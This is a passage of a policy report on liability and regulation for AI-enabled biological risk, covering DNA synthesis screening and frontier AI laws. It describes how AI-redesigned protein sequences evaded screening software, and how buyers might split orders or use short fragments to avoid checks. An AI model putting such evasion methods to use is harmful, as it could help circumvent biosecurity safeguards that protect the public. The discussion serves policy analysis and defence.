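*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Critics had objected to comparisons with nuclear weapons because weapons are under central control, face clear physical constraints and cause discrete disasters. The paper replies that its comparison is with civilian power stations. The objection still applies to engineered pandemics, because power stations share most of those features.

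The NRC knows where every American reactor is and who owns it. AI-assisted biological work is harder to track because it can involve general-purpose models, specialist design tools, DNA suppliers and laboratories in many countries, and anyone can download some of the models. A country could still license the few companies that train the largest models, but the scheme would not cover someone running an older model on their own computer, and no one would have paid a premium or a fee for that use.

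AI developers also have less control than nuclear operators over deliberate misuse. Nuclear operators are liable even for terrorism because they can guard the site with fences and armed guards. A malicious client can open an account with an AI developer and lie about his work. If that developer turns him away, he can get around its security by trying another developer or downloading a model.

Radiation also usually does most of its damage near the plant, although the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated several countries. After the Three Mile Island accident, insurers could find and pay the families who had left. A contagious pathogen multiplies as it spreads, so people in nearly every country would have claims at the same time. It would also reduce the incomes of the insurers' other customers and the tax revenue of the governments backing the fund.

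### Compensation and precaution

The sums available under these schemes are small compared with the estimated $16 trillion cost of COVID-19 to the United States. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which five developers could each pay $1 trillion.

| Scheme | Approximate maximum or stated total | Share of $16 trillion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Paris Convention, minimum required layers | €1.5 billion | 0.01% |
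| Shipowners' mutual clubs | $9 billion | 0.06% |
| Price-Anderson Act, one reactor | $16.3 billion | 0.1% |
| Price-Anderson Act, three reactors at one site | $47.8 billion | 0.3% |
| Trout's compulsory insurance, with a $200 billion cap | $200 billion | 1.25% |
| Shared residual liability, five developers | $5 trillion | 31% |

A government indemnity has no fixed limit, but Americans would fund their own compensation, mostly through taxes or government borrowing, and foreign victims might receive nothing. Trout notes that governments would also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages owed, in a disaster that threatened human survival.

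The schemes differ more in how they would affect precaution. In the earlier example, a developer could spend $2 billion to reduce the chance of a $16 trillion pandemic by 0.1 percentage points. Trout's risk-priced fee would give it the strongest reason to do so. If the surveyed experts recognised the improvement, the fee would fall by $16 billion, the full value of the precaution to society. The fee would work for attacks as well as accidents, because the developer would pay for the risk in advance, before anyone had to find a culprit or prove what caused an outbreak. It would also act as a kind of licence, because a developer that refused to pay could not legally begin training.

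Under shared residual liability, the same precaution would save each of the five developers an expected $1 billion. None would buy it alone, but together they would save $5 billion, so they could profitably split the cost. They would first have to agree on how much the precaution reduces the risk, and the company carrying it out would have to let its competitors check that the work was done.

Compulsory insurance would have a smaller effect. Even with $200 billion of cover, ten times what Trout thinks a company can buy, the precaution would reduce expected claims by only $200 million. That would not justify spending $2 billion, but even a tenth of that saving could pay for some customer checks or an outside test of the model's biological safeguards. A mutual providing the same amount of cover would have about the same incentive, and could gain more if its members' research reduced the risk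 for all of them.

A cross-border fund would give developers the least incentive to take precautions if governments financed it from general taxes, because a careless developer would pay no more than a careful one. Charging developers according to risk would strengthen that incentive, but the member countries would then need inspectors whose findings they all accepted.

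## Controls on pathogens and made-to-order DNA

An American laboratory needs a licence to keep anthrax, just as an American company needs one to run a reactor. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers about 60 microbes and toxins, including the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and the foot-and-mouth virus that escaped from Pirbright. Unlike a reactor owner, a laboratory does not have to buy liability insurance to qualify.

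### The licence to hold a pathogen

A laboratory must register before possessing, using or transferring anything on the list. Its application names the agents, the rooms and the people who will have access, and the FBI checks each person for disqualifying facts such as a felony conviction. Registration lasts up to three years. Inspectors compare stocks with records, examine locks and containment equipment, and review staff training and accident plans. The laboratory needs approval before it sends an agent to anyone else, and it must report any theft, loss or release immediately.

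The law sets maximum civil fines of $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustment for inflation. Someone who keeps a listed agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years. The government can also suspend a registration, which may hurt a laboratory more than a fine. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, an infection from a bacterium then on the list, and the university failed to report it. The CDC stopped all the university's work with listed agents in 2007, and the university paid $1 million the next year. Weil wants courts to respond to near misses in a similar way, with far larger sums, but the response to Texas A&M did not require a lawsuit.

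Inspectors can visit only the laboratories they know about, and registered laboratories still make mistakes. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that for years the Defense Department shipped live anthrax to laboratories in several states and abroad, and that unlicensed laboratories have operated until someone found them by accident.

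The list is a weakness because a newly engineered pathogen may not match anything on it, and officials usually add an agent only after scientists have recognised the danger. The virus that causes COVID-19 is not on the list, although certain laboratory-made hybrids of it with the 2003 SARS virus are. A separate federal policy on risky research, issued in July 2026, is meant to avoid this problem. It replaces oversight based on a limited list of pathogens with rules that depend on what the research could lead to (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

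The programme also covers genetic material that can produce a listed virus. But someone who orders pieces of DNA may never need a sample from a registered laboratory, so the company that makes the DNA has to notice what they are ordering.

### How suppliers check an order

In 2002 scientists announced that they had built poliovirus chemically, without starting from a natural sample. Private companies then began to guard against misuse, and in the mid-2000s they developed software that DNA suppliers could use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). But in 2006 a reporter managed to order a fragment of smallpox DNA (The Scientist, *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*).

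Synthesis screening means checking both the requested sequence and the customer before filling an order. Software compares the sequence with databases of known genes and looks for a "sequence of concern", a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. If it finds one, a specialist decides whether the match is worrying, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The supplier also confirms who the customer is and whether the order suits their work. AI developers make similar customer checks before giving biologists wider access to their models.

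The federal government published voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010. It called for checking only the closest match in a database, while members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, had a person review the whole list of matches. The federal method gave clearer answers but could overlook a dangerous match lower on the list. HHS (2023), the US health department, later broadened the guidance and said screening should eventually cover every sequence known to make an organism harmful, whether or not the government regulates that organism.

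Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that most suppliers belong to the consortium, but membership is voluntary. So the client in the running example can keep looking until he finds a company that asks no questions. Edward You, the former FBI agent who worked on the 2010 guidance, writes in Issues in Science and Technology that he would now also consult people who understand logistics and the relationships between customers and vendors. They might notice an odd purchase even when the sequence looks ordinary.

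### The test with AI-redesigned proteins

In October 2025 *Science* published a Microsoft-led study of whether AI could help a DNA order get past screening software. The team used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants, and submitted the DNA sequences for them to screening programs. The programs could not detect the variants reliably, and some performed much worse than others. The makers then updated their programs, which afterwards caught, on average, about 97% of the variants that the researchers judged most likely to work like the original protein.

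The researchers ran the test entirely on computers and did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous. The software makers had shipped their fixes before the study appeared, according to the Hindustan Times. The study is therefore evidence that the software had a weakness and that a cooperative industry can repair one quickly, but not that anyone can use AI to make a working toxin.

A 3% miss rate is more worrying if a customer can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of passing, at least one of 20 attempts would pass about 46% of the time. In practice the misses would not be independent, and most people would not know whether a design that passed would work. But because repeated attempts raise the chance of a miss, suppliers should report suspicious orders as well as refuse them. Screening software also needs regular updates, which a supplier has to pay for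 even if no customer asks for them.

### From a condition on grants to a federal policy

The White House made screening a condition of federal research money in April 2024. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a health department page, scientists with federal life-science grants would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that followed the framework. The same rule applied to benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory. Suppliers had to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025).

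Parts of the framework took effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it. The deadline for a replacement passed that August, and for more than a year afterwards suppliers did not know what the government would require.

The 2024 framework had also scheduled a stricter standard for 13 October 2026, which Ram (2026) describes as a move from resemblance to function. A supplier would have to catch a sequence because of what it does, even if it did not resemble anything on a government list. This would address the main weakness of lists, but biologists often cannot tell what an unfamiliar sequence does. Ram wrote on 2 October that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised to provide before the deadline. On 5 November, 23 days after the scheduled change, the White House replaced the whole framework.

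NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main terms of the new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which will take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them, and will try to get test orders past the suppliers.

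A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which gives the university a reason to supervise its scientists. The policy also relies on the False Claims Act, which lets a private person who knows of a fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. A technician could therefore sue a laboratory that lied about its DNA purchases, without waiting for anyone to fall ill. But the damages depend on what the government paid. If a laboratory obtained a $2 million grant by fraud, triple damages would be $6 million, plus penalties, however large an outbreak its purchases could have caused.

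The main gap is that the policy does not apply to buyers without federal funding. If the client in the running example orders the DNA with private money, he can legally choose an uncertified supplier, and the supplier can legally fill the order without checking it. Under the policy, agencies should encourage screening of all orders, but NTI finds no means of enforcing this. A later president could also revise the policy, and NIST will do its part only if it has the money. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the funding is secure, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*.

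### Why lawsuits and contracts did not produce universal screening

Tort law could in principle have made screening universal without any of these rules, because a supplier that carelessly ships dangerous DNA creates a foreseeable risk and might have to pay the victims of any resulting outbreak. But for most suppliers that possibility is too remote to justify the cost of screening.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a supplier is worth $50 million and screening would cost it $1 million a year. Screening would reduce the annual chance of its supplying the DNA for a $16 trillion pandemic by one in 100,000. That reduction would be worth $160 million a year to society but only $500 a year to the supplier, which can lose no more than $50 million. Even $500 is too high unless investigators would always trace the outbreak to the supplier and a court would always hold it liable.

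Competition makes the problem worse. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026), a review of the Senate's screening bill, puts the price of some synthetic DNA at 7 to 9 cents per base pair, so a gene of 1,000 base pairs costs $70 to $90. If that order triggers a false alarm, an hour of review by a $60-an-hour specialist uses up most of the revenue. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, said in WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands* that the price of genes keeps falling while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed. A supplier that skips the checks can charge less and deliver sooner. According to NTI, the preamble to the new federal policy acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete with such suppliers.

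Contracts alone do not correct this, because both parties to a sale save money when the supplier skips screening. A buyer could insist on screening, as the federal government now does through the conditions on its grants. Gronvall supported such a rule because it would make screening a commercial advantage instead of a burden. An AI developer or an insurer could likewise require its customers to use certified suppliers. But the requirement would mainly protect strangers, and customers who disliked it could go elsewhere.

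### The bills in Congress and the June letter

Some DNA manufacturers want Congress to make their rivals screen orders too. On 3 June 2026 their leaders signed an open letter with scientists and former officials calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Other signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, the Nobel laureate David Baker and the cryptographer Martin Hellman, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The signatories asked Congress to act that session and called their consensus "a rare moment of agreement across stakeholders that are often at odds".

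The AI executives' support deserves less weight than the manufacturers', because it is easier to support a duty that falls on another industry. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes that screening costs AI developers little, since the DNA suppliers do most of the work. The manufacturers were asking for a law that would bind them, though those that already screened would face few new costs and would gain from the burden on competitors.

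The Senate's main proposal is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Republican Tom Cotton introduced with Democrat Amy Klobuchar in January 2026. It would have the Commerce Department require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers, and would create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that the screening requirement would cover every supplier selling to American customers, and that the bill provides for audits and adversarial tests. Fleetwood's *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*, a critical article that quotes the bill, gives the maximum penalties as $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation.

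These fines are much smaller than the cost of a pandemic, but a supplier would be far more likely to have to pay one. In the invented example, the threat of a lawsuit gave the supplier a reason to spend $500 a year on screening. If the supplier expected to fail two test orders a year and pay the full $750,000 each time, spending $1 million on screening would let it avoid $1.5 million in fines. A failed test order is like a near miss, and the government can fine the supplier for it without waiting for someone to be hurt.

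ChinaTalk also describes a narrower House bill from Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan. This is probably H.R. 10197, which concerns the security of DNA and RNA synthesis in domestic and foreign trade. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), that bill was introduced on 31 August and referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Neither bill had passed by 12 November, and both will lapse unless enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress.

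ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that only a statute can prevent the rules from changing with each administration. The history of the 2024 framework supports this. A company has little reason to buy screening software for a rule that may not apply the following year.

### Suppliers abroad

An American statute would not stop foreign buyers from using foreign suppliers. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, which proposes that the United States and China discuss screening in their talks on AI. The Chinese government has reason to agree, since a pandemic that began with an unscreened order would endanger its people too.

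Some foreign companies may screen orders to keep access to the American market. The United States accounts for roughly 40% of the global synthetic biology market, according to IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*. Hopkins (2026) writes in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could therefore spread screening abroad without a treaty. The effect should be strongest on large exporters, which would find it awkward to run separate systems for different customers. A small supplier that sells only in its own country would lose no American sales by not screening.

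Hopkins also examines parallel measures in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would impose legal duties on sellers of synthetic DNA of concern. If countries define dangerous sequences differently, suppliers may have to screen the same order several ways, and a malicious customer could order from a supplier that uses the weakest definition.

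### Cost, evasion and capture

Screening can delay legitimate research, especially on the pathogens that matter most for vaccines. Fleetwood objects that S. 3741 would give officials control over the sequences scientists need to respond to an outbreak. The bill does not ban work on those sequences, but slow approvals could do harm in an emergency, so laboratories with a good record might need clearance in advance. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* that the new policy will also create a lot of work for university biosafety officers.

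A law can leave technical details to an agency that updates them regularly, which addresses an older objection that regulation is too rigid for a technology that changes quickly. Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* preferred voluntary standards with government encouragement because of this concern. Voluntary cooperation did repair the screening software quickly in 2025, but the repair helped only where suppliers used the software.

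Evasion is the most serious objection. A malicious customer could divide an order among several companies so that none of them sees the whole. Esvelt worries that such a customer could also order pieces shorter than the new policy's 50-nucleotide threshold. Suppliers could detect more divided orders if they compared records, but their customers want to keep unpublished research secret, so any shared system would have to protect that information.

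Benchtop machines let users make DNA without ordering it from a supplier. The new policy requires a machine to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gronvall points out that this rule covers only new machines. Wang reports that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but does not require it. She also notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it made from scratch.

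Supporters of screening now expect less from it alone. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026), written for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, says that new ways of assembling DNA mean suppliers cannot rely on checking gene-length orders. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and is starting a programme on contract research companies, automated laboratories and live pathogens. The programme seems sensible, because the contract laboratory in the running example may be able to stop a project after the DNA has arrived. Screening can still be worthwhile if it stops less capable people and forces others to take steps that somebody might notice.

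Mandatory screening risks regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes public rules for its own benefit, because the companies that know most about screening also stand to gain from requiring it. They could persuade officials to require expensive systems that only large suppliers can afford. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform standards would prevent capture, but its thesis draws on interviews with companies and scientists who had already spoken in favour of legislation. Free software would protect small suppliers better. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* presents one such tool, the Common Mechanism, as a way to reduce the cost of adopting screening. The tool would help only if NIST approved tools based on performance, regardless of who made them.

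### A standard for the courts

A screening law could also make negligence easier to prove. In many American states, under a doctrine called negligence per se, someone who breaks a safety law is automatically negligent if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed. If Congress required every supplier to screen and one shipped a dangerous sequence without screening it, victims in those states would not have to argue about what a reasonable supplier would have done.

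Their argument is weaker under the current federal policy, which sets conditions for grants and does not bind suppliers that sell only to private buyers. A judge could still treat NIST's standards as evidence of reasonable care, but following them would not necessarily protect a supplier. American courts usually treat safety rules as a minimum, so a supplier that passed every official test but ignored an obvious warning about a customer could still be negligent.

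Victims would also have to prove that screening would have stopped the order. This is easier than proving how much an AI model helped the client, because an expert could run the saved sequence through the screening software in use at the time and see whether it raised an alarm. The eight-year record-keeping rule would preserve that evidence at certified suppliers, but the client is more likely to have used an uncertified one. An alarm would not prove that the order would have been stopped, since a specialist might have believed the client's explanation and approved it.

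Winning against the supplier could make it harder for victims to recover from the AI developer. Where each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, the developer would argue that the supplier had broken a clear legal duty, while the developer's own duty was uncertain. If the jury agreed and assigned most of the fault to a supplier worth $50 million, the supplier could pay almost none of the victims' losses, and the developer would owe only its smaller share.

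## Testing, audits and the power to stop a model: frontier AI laws

A law requiring every DNA supplier to screen its orders would give courts a clear standard of care. AI developers have had no such standard, but several legislatures have tried to write one since 2024. California's legislature passed the first American bill of this kind, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

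### The bill California vetoed

SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (single calculations) and more than $100 million of computing power. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill would have barred it from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year from 2026.

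The definition of critical harm covered the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties. It also covered certain cyberattacks and crimes by a poorly supervised model, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. A model's answers did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably find the same information elsewhere.

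The bill would have let California's attorney general sue, but not victims. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to $100 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing. For a repeat violation, the limit was 30%. The bill would also have helped victims who sued in tort, because it stated a duty of care and required developers to keep records of their tests. It would have voided contract terms that made customers take on liability for a violation in return for access. Developers' indemnity clauses now try to shift liability for other claims to customers in a similar way.

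Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated models based on their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models could do equal damage. This criticism was fair for biology, because the models researchers used to design viruses that infect bacteria took far less computing power than the bill's threshold.

SB 1047 combined some of the four instruments that later laws have relied on. Disclosure rules require a developer to publish how it handles risk. Mandatory testing or audit requires somebody to check the model or the company. A power to halt lets an official or a judge stop a model already in development or use. A licensing requirement bars the developer from releasing a model until an official approves it. SB 1047 relied mainly on disclosure and testing. The attorney general could have asked a court for an order against a dangerous model,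 but the developer would have decided for itself whether a new model was safe to release.

### Disclosure and audit in the states

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, which are based on tests they choose and run themselves.

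SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. One of the listed causes is expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

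New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

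Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses largely the same definitions and thresholds. It goes further than the other two laws by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million of revenue and begins in 2028, a year after the rest of the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The fines match New York's, and only Illinois's attorney general can enforce the law. Developers must report critical incidents to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026).

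An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer has followed a framework that the developer wrote itself, so a company that promises little can pass more easily than one that promises a lot. The fines are also far smaller than the $2 billion cost of the precaution in the earlier example, so they may be enough to make a developer publish a document, but they won't make it spend heavily on safety.

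None of the three laws lets victims of an outbreak sue for a violation. California and New York don't make compliance a defence in tort, and Illinois's main addition to their model was an audit rather than legal protection for developers. The laws could still help victims indirectly. If a developer published a promise to block certain biological questions and then failed to do so, the broken promise would be good evidence of carelessness, and victims could find it without searching the company's internal files.

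### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test the model, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble mentions the danger that models will make weapons easier to develop. A voluntary code of practice helps developers show that they comply. Developers who follow it must always assess the risk of biological weapons and should generally involve outside evaluators.

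These duties began in August 2025 for new models. A year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $70 billion of sales could be fined up to $2.1 billion, slightly more than the cost of the precaution. The Commission can also test a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

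The Act does not entitle victims to damages. But under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a product defective if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed. A European who caught the disease in the running example might therefore use a breach of the Act to prove her case. Complying with the Act would not by itself protect a developer from liability.

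### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Dean Ball has proposed a voluntary scheme to reward developers for accepting outside checks. Private bodies, which the government would license and supervise, would set safety standards and certify developers that met them. A developer would have protection from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models as long as it stayed certified.

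The earlier example shows why this could work. Under strict liability, the company worth $1 trillion expected to pay $3 billion and had no reason to buy the $2 billion precaution. If the company could get complete protection from liability by taking the precaution a certifier required, it would save $1 billion by accepting. This arrangement has the same effect as a negligence rule, except that the company learns the standard in advance instead of from a jury afterwards.

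But the exchange works only if the developer fears liability. If it thought a court would make it pay only half the time, its expected liability would fall to $1.5 billion and it would do better without the certificate. Existing law on misuse is probably at least that uncertain. The exchange would also leave the malicious client's victims with no claim against the only company in the example that could pay much. And since developers could choose among certifiers, a lenient one might attract the most customers unless officials quickly revoked its licence.

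California has enacted part of this idea. An early version of SB 813 would have let certification protect developers in civil suits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026). By January 2026, the bill proposed a state commission on AI standards, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). At a later stage, the bill would have had the commission write both minimum and more demanding standards for auditors to apply, according to the California Assembly analysis.

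LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 and takes effect in January 2027. The Office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, describes a voluntary framework in which independent verification organisations, subject to rules about their expertise and methods, assess AI systems. The law follows Ball in using private verifiers under public supervision, but it appears to have dropped the protection from lawsuits that was meant to persuade developers to join. A developer might still seek an assessment to reassure customers or insurers, or to show a jury that it had been careful, but one that expected to fail would have little reason to apply.

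### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would give the federal government its own power to stop a model. Under the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), every developer that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model would have to publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also need a public framework and an annual audit. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

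Developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would assess whether the company's safeguards were adequate. This is harder than checking whether the company had followed its own framework. The Commerce Department could revoke the licence of a verifier that approved inadequate safeguards.

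The bill's test for adequate safeguards has a weakness, however, because it accepts them if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $100 billion of benefits and has a 0.3% chance of causing a $16 trillion pandemic, an expected cost of $48 billion. The model would pass the test even if the developer had refused to spend $2 billion on a precaution that would reduce the expected cost by $16 billion. A court applying negligence law would ask whether that precaution was worth its price, but a verifier applying the bill's definition would not have to.

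The verifier would have more legal protection than the developer. People injured in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from the PREP Act, which protects vaccine makers. Without some protection, few firms might agree to assess a risk that could bankrupt them, but under this rule victims could not sue a verifier that was merely careless. The bill would leave ordinary tort claims against the developer in place.

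Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk has almost the same meaning as in SB 53, and includes biological-weapons help that is not publicly available. The secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, without waiting for a full technical assessment. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. The developer could ask the department for a hearing within ten days, but could not normally go to court until the order became final. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years, whatever the company's assets.

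The secretary could limit an order to particular users, uses or means of access instead of shutting a model down completely. For example, officials could stop unvetted customers from getting help with virology and leave the rest of the service running.

### Who should be able to stop a model?

The American government has already forced a company to withdraw its best models without such a statute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company cut off every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a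 model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in October. The government could block a model only if it threatened a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe, which the draft defines as over $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

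Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers would have to test their models and report critical incidents, and evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review the results. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that developers could pay their evaluators directly, provided the payment did not depend on the findings. The draft implements a framework that Anthropic published in June. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework would apply to models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations from companies with more than $500 million of AI revenue or $1 billion of AI research spending. The framework's fines would depend on global revenue.

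A company that lost its two best models for nearly three weeks has an obvious interest in making the next order harder to obtain. But a wrong order could badly harm a developer and its customers, and a judge might catch a mistake that officials had missed. Involving a judge would add delay, though a judge can hear an urgent request within days. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

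Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the government intervene after harm had begun. It covers hosted AI systems that used more than $100 million of computing in training and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Operators would have to be able to shut a system down or cut off a particular account, and the homeland security secretary could order them to do so after certain incidents. One such incident is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. Fines could reach $2 million a day, and $20 million for violating the emergency provisions. The bill would not create a right for victims to sue or a defence for developers who are sued.

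According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill, which would give the federal government power to block models and would impose a duty of care on developers. If victims could rely on that duty in court, they would have less trouble establishing that a developer owed them a duty of care, the first element of a negligence claim. The senators had published no text by mid-September.

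### A licence before release

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If developers then needed the agency's approval to resume, the pause would become a licensing system.

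The bill defines superintelligence partly by whether a system can speed up AI research, break into secured systems or keep running when people try to shut it down. A model could give excellent virology instruction and have none of these abilities. The pause on advanced development would therefore matter more for engineered pandemics than the ban on release.

The table compares the laws and proposals. None would let victims of a pandemic sue a developer for breaking its rules.

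| Law or proposal | Main instruments | Who tests or checks | Largest fine | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Testing, audit, ban on unreasonably risky release | Developer and outside auditor | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Disclosure | Developer | $1 million | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Disclosure | Developer | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
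| SB 315, Illinois | Disclosure, annual audit | Developer and outside auditor | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| SB 813, California | Voluntary certification | Independent verifier | None for staying out | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Testing, power to restrict | Developer, sometimes the Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
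| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure, audit, power to halt | Developer and licensed verifier | $10 million a day | Pending in the House |
| Anthropic's draft | Testing, halt by court order | Developer and registered evaluator | Tied to revenue in its framework | Not introduced |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Power to halt | Government, after an order | $20 million a day | Pending in the House |

### Federal bills and state law

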